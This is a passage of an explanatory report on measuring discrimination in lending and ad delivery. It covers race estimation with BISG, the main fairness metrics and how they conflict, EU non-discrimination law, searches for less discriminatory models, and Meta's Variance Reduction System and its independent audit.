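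Chen and colleagues use invented examples to show how much this choice matters. Suppose 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and group B 70% of the poor one, and the analyst knows only where each applicant lives. With a 50% cut-off, the analyst labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The table gives the gap in approval rates between A and B, in percentage points, under three lending policies. The first two come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second.

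| Approvals in the rich neighbourhood | Approvals in the poor neighbourhood | True gap | Gap with a 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of A, 100% of B | Nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% of A, 80% of B | 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% of A, 70% of B | 30% of A, 20% of B | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Weighting is accurate when the lender treats neighbours alike. In the last row, the lender treats B worse than A within each neighbourhood, the situation that most resembles deliberate discrimination, and weighting misses more than a quarter of the gap. This happens because the analyst sees only each neighbourhood's average approval rate, not the difference between neighbours.

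Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. They estimated race from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small neighbourhood, and compared the results with what applicants had reported. Cut-offs overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. The overstatement tended to grow with the cut-off, partly because higher cut-offs left more applicants unlabelled. A 50% cut-off left out 6.5% of applicants, and a 90% cut-off left out 63%. The Black and Hispanic applicants who were still labelled lived in the most segregated tracts, where their approval rates were lower than elsewhere.

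The true value in these data lay between the two estimates, but they are not reliable upper and lower limits, because both are too high in the second row of the table. The public mortgage records omit surnames, so the study did not test BISG itself. *Imputing Race*, which compares several methods on pandemic relief loans to businesses, also warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

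### The car-loan settlements

US car dealers who arrange loans can often mark up the lender's interest rate. In 2013 the car lender Ally agreed to a $98 million settlement after federal agencies alleged that minority borrowers had paid higher markups. The CFPB had used BISG in the analysis behind the case, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

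Lenders objected that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had accused them of disparities without explaining how it determined borrowers' race. The bureau published its method in 2014, which Auto Finance News' *CFPB Publishes Methodology For Determining Race* called a step toward greater transparency. That year, a study commissioned by a lenders' trade association reported significant bias and high error rates when the method was tested with an 80% cut-off, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology*. An attempt in the same study to reproduce the bureau's estimates from its published code failed, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021). Republicans on a House committee called the method "junk science".

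The trade association had an interest in the result, but Chen and colleagues' later work explains why an 80% cut-off would tend to overstate a gap. This does not mean that Ally's borrowers faced no gap, or that weighting would have exaggerated it. Both the industry study and the bureau's check used mortgage applicants, because their race is on record, so neither measured the error among car buyers. Ally settled, so no court tested the estimates.

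The CFPB has stopped using disparate impact, but Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. For most loans other than mortgages, that means continuing to estimate race.

### What no estimate can settle

Kallus and colleagues asked how much anyone can learn about a racial gap in loan decisions when no dataset contains both race and the decisions. The lender's records contain names, addresses and decisions, and the census links names and addresses to race.

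Suppose 80 of the 100 applicants in a neighbourhood are Black and 20 are white, and the lender approves 70 of them. At least 50 of the successful applicants must be Black, because there are only 20 white applicants. All 70 could be. The approval rate for Black applicants is therefore somewhere between 63% and 88%, while the rate for white applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%. For people with the same surname and address, the general rule is:

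max(0, P(approved) + P(Black) − 1) ≤ P(Black and approved) ≤ min(P(approved), P(Black))

Combining these limits across all surnames and places gives the full range of gaps that fit the data. Collecting more records of the same kind can narrow that range only so far. Narrowing it further requires information that better predicts race or the decisions, or assumptions about how the lender behaves.

Kallus and colleagues tried this on about 15,000 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range contained both the true gap and zero, so they could not tell from the data whether there was a gap at all. Surname and street address predict race much better than county and income do, so BISG, which uses them, should do better, though the study could not show by how much. In a medical example that used genetic data instead, the ranges were narrow.

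The mortgage ranges are so wide partly because they allow for extreme behaviour, such as a lender that approves every white applicant in a neighbourhood before any Black one. If a regulator has good reason to assume that white applicants do at least as well as their Black neighbours, Chen and colleagues' results imply that the gap is at least as large as the weighted estimate. Treating that estimate as exact requires the stronger assumption that race makes no difference among people with the same name and address, which rules out in advance some of the disparity the test is meant to detect.

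### How wrong labels hide skew in ads

Ad auditors have less data than lenders because platforms report totals, not who saw an ad. The paired-ad audits of race worked around this by using voter records. A few US states, mostly in the South, publish the race that voters gave when they registered. These records are cheap, and auditors who use them don't have to guess anyone's race, but they leave out people who have not registered and limit audits to the same few states. Auditors could use BISG to work in other states.

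Imana and colleagues calculated how using BISG labels instead of recorded race affects a paired-ad audit. Suppose the auditor targets 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half labelled white. The first ad reaches 5.7% of the Black people and 7.3% of the white people, while the second reaches 6.5% of each group. If every label is right, Black people make up 43.5% of the first ad's audience and 50% of the second's. The 6.5-point gap gives a z statistic of about 4.1, far above the 1.64 threshold for their one-sided test.

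With the North Carolina error rates, half of the people labelled Black are not Black, so the two labelled groups see the first ad at more similar rates. The researchers' formulas give a measured gap of 2.2 points and a z of about 1.4. The true skew is unchanged, but the auditor would report no significant difference. If neither ad is skewed, labelling errors do not create a gap, because they affect both ads equally.

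In the mortgage data, by contrast, labels based on a cut-off exaggerated the gap. The results differ because neighbourhood is related to both the race label and the loan decision in lending, while the ad model assumes that delivery depends on people's true race and not on the clues that BISG uses. Imana and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that Meta's delivery system uses detailed behavioural data, which probably track race more closely than BISG does. But Meta reportedly acknowledged in the Dutch case that its algorithm also uses location, so BISG labels could exaggerate the skew of some real ads.

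The researchers propose a correction in four steps.

1. Apply BISG to people whose race is on record, and measure how often each label is wrong.
2. Take the numbers of people labelled Black and white who saw the first ad, and solve for the two unknowns, the overall delivery rate and the strength of the skew.
3. Use these to calculate how many viewers in each labelled group belong elsewhere, and adjust the totals.
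4. Run the usual test on the adjusted totals.

In simulated ads aimed at 10,000 people, the ordinary test missed skews in which Black users' chance of seeing the ad was roughly 8% to 26% below the normal rate, but the corrected test found them. The ordinary test missed less with larger audiences or a stricter cut-off for the labels.

The correction, however, enlarges chance differences as well as real ones. The test does not allow for this, so it will probably raise more false alarms than its stated rate of one in 20. Imana and colleagues leave this uncertainty, along with trials on real ads, to future work. An auditor also needs error rates for people like those in the audience, and the voter records that supply them come from only a few states.

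### The privacy objection

A company that tests for racial discrimination with BISG guesses people's race from their names and addresses, and a company that wanted to discriminate might do the same. Someone could steal the resulting list or use it to exclude people. Corpus and Koenecke add that inferred labels deny users control over how a platform classifies them, and that an advertiser who wanted to use BISG would have to buy users' surnames and addresses from data brokers. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Ethics and Empathy in Using Imputation to Disaggregate Data for Racial Equity* (2021), a case study of adding estimated race to credit bureau records, warns that estimating missing race data can do as much harm as leaving it missing, or more.

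Refusing to estimate traits for bias research does not stop platforms from inferring them, because advertisers pay for precise targeting. Facebook halted its staff's research into bias against users in its African American category but let advertisers keep using the category. The law can also treat measuring bias differently from making decisions. US regulators have used estimated race to look for disparate impact, but lenders may not use it to decide who gets a loan.

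Encryption can make the separation harder to breach. In a simple version, each applicant splits their answer into two random numbers that add up to it. A Black applicant, recorded as 1, might send 738 to the lender and −737 to a regulator. An applicant who is not Black, recorded as 0, might send −212 and 212. Neither number reveals the answer by itself. If the lender and the regulator each add up their numbers for the approved applicants and then combine the totals, they learn how many of those applicants are Black, but not which ones. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a more elaborate system for encrypted fairness checks in *Blind Justice* (2018). Applicants still have to provide the information for these methods to work.

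When applicants have not reported their race or gender, *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes estimating each group's share among approved applicants and among refused applicants, rather than trying to label each person correctly.

Meta estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to its measurements to protect users' privacy, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The noise barely changes a count of several thousand people but can heavily distort a count of a few dozen. It also partly shields Meta from scrutiny, because the outside reviewer that checks the company's compliance receives only the privacy-protected totals, not the underlying data, and so cannot tell whether Meta counted correctly.

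## What the main fairness metrics measure in lending, advertising and search

An auditor who has recorded or estimated everyone's race still has to choose what to compare. One metric measures how often people in each group get a loan, another measures how often the lender misjudges them, and the same lender can appear fair by one and unfair by the other. To choose between them, the auditor must settle what the decision is, what the correct outcome would have been, and whom to count as eligible. These questions are easiest to answer for loans.

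### One lender, two groups

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same loan. If all of them got it, 800 people from A and 600 from B would repay. Using a credit score, the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay, and 90% of the people it approves do repay.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay, approved | 720 | 540 |
| Would repay, refused | 80 | 60 |
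| Would default, approved | 80 | 60 |
| Would default, refused | 120 | 340 |
| All approved | 800 | 600 |

A lender satisfies one of the main group metrics if the rate in the second column below is the same for A and B.

| Metric | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | P(approved) | 80% | 60% |
| Equal opportunity | P(approved given would repay) | 90% | 90% |
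| Equalised odds | The rate above, and P(approved given would default) | 90% and 40% | 90% and 15% |
| Predictive parity | P(repays given approved) | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration | P(repays given score), at every score | 90% if approved, 40% if refused | 90% if approved, 15% if refused |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other metrics. In the calibration row, "approve" and "refuse" are the only two scores. The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity. Here the ratio of the approval rates is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, just below the 0.8 threshold.

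Members of B can object that the lender approves fewer of them. Refused applicants from A can also object, because 40% of them would have repaid, compared with 15% of those refused from B. It is less clear which group should object to the gap among would-be defaulters, because the lender may be more lenient towards A or may be leaving more of A's members with debts they can't pay.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, which they considered seriously flawed. A lender can achieve demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, a lender that correctly predicted who would repay and approved only those applicants would violate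 demographic parity.

### Why the metrics conflict

The lender in the example could not have closed the gap among would-be defaulters while keeping its two 90% rates. Let p be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, and t the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves. Then:

P(approved given would default) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t

This is 4 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 40%, for A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 15%, for B. Since v and t are the same for both groups, the difference comes entirely from p, the *base rate*.

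Chouldechova (2017, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*) derived this relationship while studying COMPAS, a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The score's developer replied that the label was equally accurate for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label equally accurate for both groups had to produce unequal errors.

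*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. The three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who would repay, and the same average score across groups for people who would default. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

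The conflict between calibration and equal error rates shrinks as the groups' repayment rates get closer. If 790 members of B would repay instead of 600, the rates among would-be defaulters would be 40% and 38%, a gap few people would worry about. Perfect prediction would remove the conflict but not the gap in approvals, because in the original example the lender would approve 800 people from A and 600 from B.

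Requiring the lender to meet a different metric would lead to more defaults in B. To match A's error rates, the lender would have to approve 160 people in B who would default, instead of 60, and the share of B's loans that are repaid would fall to 77%. To approve 800 people from each group, it would have to lend to at least 200 people in B who would default, even if its predictions were perfect.

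Hardt and colleagues used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how much profit a lender would lose by satisfying each fairness metric. For each metric, they gave every racial group its own cut-off, chosen to maximise the lender's profit.

| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
| --- | --- |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
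| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds costs the lender so much because the score is less accurate for some groups, and the lender has to predict as badly for everyone as it does for the group that is hardest to predict. The scores are old, and a US lender also could not legally set cut-offs by race. More recent research keeps one rule for everyone and looks for a better model, an approach that seems to cost much less.

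### Treating similar people alike

A system can satisfy a group metric and still treat individuals unfairly. A bank could achieve demographic parity by showing its best credit card to the members of group B least likely to want it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) therefore proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Its main example was a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. Capital One used these segments to decide which card to show each visitor.

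The principle needs a measure of how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for a yes-or-no decision the rule is:

|P(x approved) − P(y approved)| ≤ d(x, y)

If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 75% and 85%. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule because applicants just above it have a 100% chance of approval and those just below it have a 0% chance. To comply, a lender would have to decide borderline cases partly by lottery.

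The hard part is agreeing on the distance. The test of Upstart's prices changed only a fictional applicant's college, so it was in effect a test of individual fairness with a Howard graduate and a New York University graduate at distance zero. Upstart could reply that graduates of the two colleges earn different amounts and so are not alike as borrowers. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set the distance and that it should be public. That would make the disagreement public, but people would still have to resolve it.

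### Positions in a ranking

Rankings need another kind of metric, one that gives more weight to the top of the list. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, measure how much attention each position gets. A common approximation is:

exposure at position j = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

The top position has an exposure of 1, the third 0.5 and the sixth 0.36. Suppose six people are looking for work as software engineers. The three men would suit 80%, 79% and 78% of employers, and the three women 77%, 76% and 75%. A site that ranks them by relevance puts all the men first. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, or 45% less, although their average relevance differs by only three percentage points. (The paper puts the gap in exposure at 30%, but its other calculations imply the larger figure.)

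One remedy is demographic parity of exposure, which gives both groups the same average. Another makes exposure proportional to relevance:

exposure of A ÷ relevance of A = exposure of B ÷ relevance of B

In the relevance ranking, men get about 1.75 times as much exposure as women for the same relevance. Singh and Joachims call the proportional rule a "disparate treatment" constraint, but it has little to do with the legal test of that name.

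No fixed order of the six people can satisfy either rule exactly, so the site has to alternate between several orders. In this example, equalising exposure reduced a standard measure of the list's usefulness to employers by less than half a percent. The reduction would be much larger if the women suited only 1% to 3% of employers, because equal exposure does not depend on relevance and would still place them near the top.

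*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) applies the proportional rule to individuals over many searches. The total attention each person receives, divided by their total relevance, should be the same for everyone. Two equally relevant candidates can take turns in first place, since only one can hold it in any single search.

Both papers take relevance as given, which is a serious weakness when the concern is discrimination. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the three-point gap in the example could exist because 3% of employers are prejudiced against women. Proportional exposure would then preserve the effect of that prejudice. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when the relevance scores are probably biased and nobody knows how to correct them.

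### Applying the metrics to an ad and a page of images

| Metric | A job ad open to both sexes | Image results for "CEO" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Compares the share of men and women who saw the ad, once the auditor has decided who was eligible | Compares the share of women pictured with a base that the auditor chooses |
| Equal opportunity, equalised odds | Need to know who would have wanted the ad among people who never saw it | Do not apply, because no picture of a real chief executive is an error |
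| Predictive parity, calibration | Compare click rates at the same prediction, or among everyone who saw the ad | Can compare clicks on pictures, which reflect searchers' tastes |
| Individual fairness | Needs an agreed measure of how alike two users are as potential applicants | Needs an agreed measure of how well two pictures answer the query |
| Exposure | Can count repeat showings and prominence | Gives pictures at the top more weight |

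Suppose an employer targets 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the ad reaches 3,000 of the men and 1,000 of the women. This violates demographic parity, because the ad reached 30% of the men and 10% of the women. But if only 6,000 of the men and 2,000 of the women went online while the ad was running, it reached half of the online users in each group, and an auditor who counts only those users will find no disparity. The result therefore depends on which users form the base for the percentages. Meta's Variance Reduction System uses the people eligible to see the ad.

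Suppose also that 2% of the men and 2% of the women who saw the ad clicked on it. These equal click rates satisfy predictive parity, but they don't show whether interested men and women had the same chance of seeing the ad. That also depends on how many people who missed the ad would have clicked, which the platform's records don't show. If 1% of the men and 1% of the women who missed it would have clicked, the platform reached 46% of the interested men and 18% of the interested women. If none of them would have clicked, it reached everyone who was interested.

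Kleinberg and colleagues' fairness condition for ads is that a woman who wants to see an ad should get the same score as a man who does. This is hard to measure because platforms record clicks, which are only a rough sign that someone wanted to see the ad. Many people who would make good mechanics ignore job ads, and some who click on them don't intend to apply.

Lenders have the same problem in a milder form. The lender in the worked example would learn that 90% of its loans in each group were repaid, but not that it had refused 80 good borrowers from A and 60 from B. It can therefore confirm predictive parity from its own records, but not equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting a default on any of a person's accounts, so they had outcomes even for people one lender had refused, as long as another had lent to them.

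For image results, the choice of baseline matters even more than for ads. Women made up 11% of the "CEO" images in the study discussed earlier, which is about two-fifths of their share of American chief executives and about a fifth of their share of the population. Proportional exposure uses another baseline, what searchers want to see, including any stereotypes they hold. If 73% of searchers wanted pictures of men and 27% wanted pictures of women, ranking by relevance could fill the first page with men, while proportional exposure would give women about 27% of the attention, assuming equal numbers of pictures to choose from.

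Ads that suggest a person has been arrested are unusual among search results because the suggestion can be checked against arrest records. An auditor with access to those records could compare how often such ads appear beside the names of Black and white people who have never been arrested. This would test whether false positive rates are equal, which is one of the two conditions of equalised odds.

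Even complete records of group, score and outcome would not show what causes a gap between groups. Hardt and colleagues compare two invented scores. One uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The other uses wealth, which in their example directly determines repayment. They chose the numbers so that group, score and outcome are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so any metric calculated from those three gives the same result. Yet the first score looks like proxy discrimination, while the second reflects an inequality in wealth. To tell them apart, an auditor must know what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

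### Which metric fits European law

European courts have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, which US agencies published in 1978. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) gives the example of *Seymour-Smith*, a case about a rule that required employees to have two years' service to claim compensation for dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The EU's Court of Justice thought the percentage of women did not appear to be considerably smaller, but it set no threshold for later cases.

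*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, identifies another test implicit in some of the Court's reasoning. Under that test, a rule looks discriminatory if the protected group makes up most of the people it harms and a minority of those it favours. The test works reasonably well for women, who are about half the population, but badly for small minorities. If a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees adopts a rule that harms all 10 Black employees, it can pass the test by harming 10 white employees as well.

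The three researchers prefer to start from demographic disparity, which exists when a group's share of the refusals is larger than its share of the approvals. In the worked example, B accounts for 67% of refusals and 43% of approvals. They then repeat the comparison among people who are alike in some respect that might justify different treatment. They call this measure *conditional demographic disparity*:

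share of B among refused people with attribute R > share of B among approved people with attribute R

Suppose the lender approves 90% of applicants with low debts and 40% of those with high debts, whatever their group, and that 800 people in A but 400 in B have low debts. This produces the 800 and 600 approvals in the example. The disparity disappears once the auditor takes debt into account, because B makes up a third of both the approved and the refused among people with low debts, and three-quarters of both among people with high debts.

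The same pattern appeared in real graduate admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, published in 1975. The university had admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, and within departments there was no general bias against them.

The result depends on whether debt, or a department, is an acceptable reason for different treatment. If B's members owe more because earlier lenders overcharged them, adjusting for debt hides that discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* leaves judges to decide which reasons are acceptable and how large a disparity is too large. It proposes the measure as a way to give courts consistent evidence, rather than to automate the verdict.

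Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell divide fairness metrics into two kinds in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. A metric is *bias preserving* if a model that perfectly predicts its training labels always satisfies it. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and calibration are bias preserving. Demographic parity is *bias transforming*, because such a model can fail it. They argue that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination, so a company that relies on a bias-preserving metric may have to justify accepting the inequality in its data.

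That argument is strongest when the labels record someone's past decisions. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest built a model partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions. A model that perfectly reproduced a prejudiced loan officer's decisions would satisfy equalised odds when tested against them. The argument is weaker when the labels record repayment, since a borrower who defaults is often worse off for having received the loan, although past discrimination may have made repayment harder.

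*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* doubts that any metric or threshold can stand in for legal compliance. Demographic parity also rests on the assumption that differences in the recorded outcomes should not count, either because the records are wrong or because they reflect injustice. The paper also warns about how companies enforce a metric, since software can equalise approvals by refusing more people from group A, and the Court of Justice has rejected this kind of levelling down. In *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, it held that an employer had to extend a benefit to the excluded workers instead of withdrawing it from the others.

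Setting a lower cut-off for B might avoid levelling down, but it resembles a quota, and the Court allows only flexible quotas. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that not every correction to a model counts as *positive action*, the EU term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group. The distinction matters because companies must avoid discrimination, while positive action is optional and strictly limited.

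Experiments also give little support for a universal fairness metric. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023), in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, trained models to satisfy demographic parity on three standard datasets and measured conditional disparity as well. The correction performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that whether a model is legally fair depends on the case and the justification offered.

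### Searching for a less discriminatory model

At the third step of a US disparate impact case, the claimant has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but doesn't have to prove that the lender failed a particular fairness metric. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects this step to *model multiplicity*, which means that many models can be equally accurate at the same task. These models make mistakes about different people, so some burden a protected group less than others.

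*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares many models trained on the same public data. The highest and lowest disparate impact often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. Choosing the least discriminatory model therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was a set of random forests trained on US mortgage data, where accuracy could fall by about 5%. Lenders have more data and more informative variables than the researchers did, so their results may differ.

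These costs seem small compared with the losses that Hardt and colleagues calculated, partly because the goals differ. Hardt and colleagues kept one score and moved the cut-offs until the groups matched exactly. A developer searching for a less discriminatory model settles for the smallest gap available at an acceptable cost. The finished model also does not have to use race, although the developer needs recorded or estimated race to compare the candidate models.

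A developer could go on training models indefinitely, so the 2025 paper offers an algorithm that puts an upper limit on the likely benefit of training more. This could give a lender a defensible reason to stop. The fairest of several thousand models probably did well partly by chance, because of the particular loans in the test, so the lender should check it again on new loans.

Practice varies widely, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of lenders' fairness programmes. Some companies train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1% to 2% of the best. Others search much less thoroughly. Participants said regulators had never specified which metric to use or how to run the tests.

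In late 2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reported that several federal and state regulators had told firms to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The CFPB's retreat from disparate impact has since weakened that pressure. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) examines using the ban on unfair and deceptive practices instead, but notes that the Trump administration is also sceptical of applying it to discrimination. Researchers have done little to turn either that ban or disparate impact law into something a developer can measure.

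A search within these limits cannot resolve every conflict between metrics. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, compares the company's profits on loans to different groups. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, its loans to that group should earn more. At this lender, loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other racial groups, and loans to men earned less than loans to women. By that test, the lender held Black borrowers and men to a looser standard, because its model underestimated their risk. Adding race and gender to the model would correct its calibration but would be disparate treatment under US law.

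## Meta's Variance Reduction System: a fairness metric written into a court settlement

In June 2022 Meta agreed to fixed limits on how skewed the audiences of its housing ads could be. The limits are a loose form of demographic parity, and a federal court was to oversee Meta's compliance for four years.

The agreement ended the dispute HUD began in 2019. Facebook chose to have HUD's charge heard in federal court, so the case passed to the Justice Department. The department sued on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The court approved it six days later.

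The suit challenged Meta's targeting menu, lookalike tools and delivery algorithms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), the suit alleged that Meta engaged in disparate treatment by designing algorithms that rely on protected traits, and that the algorithms had a disparate impact because their results differed between groups. The case settled, so no court ruled on either theory.

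Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The change to ad delivery mattered far more. Meta had until the end of 2022 to build a system that satisfied the department; otherwise, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would continue. Meta built the *Variance Reduction System* (VRS), and in January 2023 the two sides told the court that they had agreed on numerical targets for it.

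### From the eligible audience to the bid

VRS compares the people who see an ad with those who could have seen it, then changes the ad's bids to make the two groups more similar. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) and the later study by Imana and colleagues describe the steps.

1. Meta takes the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all the ads shown to these users went to each group, such as women. This is the group's *eligible ratio*.
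2. Once the new ad has appeared often enough, Meta calculates what share of its showings went to each group. This is the *delivery ratio*.
3. Meta combines the differences between these ratios into one number, the *variance*.
4. If the ratios differ, the software raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. It repeats the measurement throughout the campaign.

The formula for the third step is:

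variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and 40% of an ad's showings go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Halving the sum avoids double counting, because moving a tenth of the showings from women to men would close both differences at once. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else, the average squared distance from the mean.)

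Meta calculates variance separately for gender and for race. It takes gender from users' own profiles and does not count times an ad is shown to people whose gender it does not know. For race it uses BISG with a 50% cut-off and four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Wrong BISG labels can hide skew, so an ad's true racial skew may be larger than VRS measures. Meta also planned to correct for age but launched the system without that correction.

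The eligible ratio is each group's share of ad showings rather than its share of people. If an ad is open to 1,000 men who each saw 200 ads last month and 1,000 women who each saw 300, the eligible ratios are 40% and 60%, and the ad has a variance of zero when 40% of its showings go to men. VRS therefore leaves uncorrected any skew that arises because one group spends more time on the platform.

Meta trained the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce variance whatever its cause, including predicted relevance and competition among advertisers. VRS therefore doesn't have to separate those two causes, which auditors have struggled to do. The calculation also leaves out the relevance defence, so VRS is still designed to show an ad to women even if they really are less interested in it.

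VRS reduces the variance by multiplying an ad's bid in the auction by an extra factor. In the earlier example, a job ad with a bid of 10 was worth 0.25 when the user was a man and 0.15 when the user was a woman. The best rival ad was worth 0.20, so only men saw the job ad. A factor of 1.6 for women would raise the job ad's value to 0.21, enough to win, but would make the ad more expensive. A factor of 0.7 for men would also reduce the variance, but it would cut the ad's value to 0.19, and men would no longer see the ad in slots it used to win.

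VRS chooses the factor without looking up the user's sex or race. It receives the ad's latest variance, with random noise added for privacy, and a numerical summary of the user. A model trained on past data then predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. This can work only if the summary carries some information about which groups the user probably belongs to. VRS therefore depends on redundant encoding, which had kept Special Ad Audiences skewed after Facebook removed gender from their inputs.

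### What counts as compliance

The settlement requires only a set percentage of housing ads to stay within a limit in each four-month period. Imana and colleagues list these percentages as follows.

| Size of ad | Within 10% for gender | Within 5% for gender | Within 10% for estimated race | Within 5% for estimated race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 300 showings | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
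| At least 1,000 showings | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

Ads shown fewer than 300 times have no target. Meta points out that the system has few chances to find a correction that works when an ad is shown so few times.

A 10% limit is fairly lenient. The ad with a 40/60 split just meets it, although men get only two-thirds as many showings as women, a ratio well below the four-fifths rule. Small groups have even less protection. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10%, an ad shown to none of them has a variance of 10% and still passes. There is no evidence that VRS produces such ads. But the formula gives a loss of ten percentage points the same weight for a large group, which would lose only a small part of its share of showings, as for a small group, which might lose all of it.

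Meta had no accepted standard of fairness to copy. In the company's technical paper on VRS, Mashayekhi et al. (2023) write that even experts have struggled to explain what fairness should mean in particular contexts. The limits were a compromise between Meta and the regulator that had sued it.

### The official account

Before VRS launched, the Justice Department concluded that it would substantially reduce the variance in housing ads. In the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), one senior official called the settlement a new standard for dealing with discrimination by machine learning, and another expected it to serve as a warning to other technology companies.

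Meta has also presented the system as a success. Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, had confirmed in its first two reports that Meta met the agreed standards. In October 2023 Meta extended VRS to job and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement did not require, and promised to extend it to housing and job ads in Canada. It announced no such plan for Europe, where the Dutch and French complaints about job ads arose.

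Guidehouse's reports are weaker evidence than they seem. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, though the department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies and checks the results against the targets. It doesn't run its own ads or see data on what the correction costs advertisers. The settlement entitled Guidehouse to any information it needed to verify compliance, with the court deciding disputes, but according to Imana and colleagues, the firm has no access to Meta's internal data.

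### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the first outside test of VRS on live ads. They could not compare housing ads with and without the system, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser has not declared as one. So they ran two copies of each ad for something other than housing, declaring one as a housing ad to switch VRS on and leaving the other undeclared to keep it off.

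The experiment used six ads whose audiences were expected to be skewed. One was for a hair product associated with Black women, one for golf, two for universities, one for an insurance product and one for a financial product. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and appeared about 1,500 times. Each target audience contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter file, balanced by race and sex. Six ads, two traits and three repetitions gave 36 pairs.

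The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. This meant that, unlike ads in an ordinary paired-ad audit, they did not face exactly the same competition. The three repetitions reduce this problem but do not remove it.

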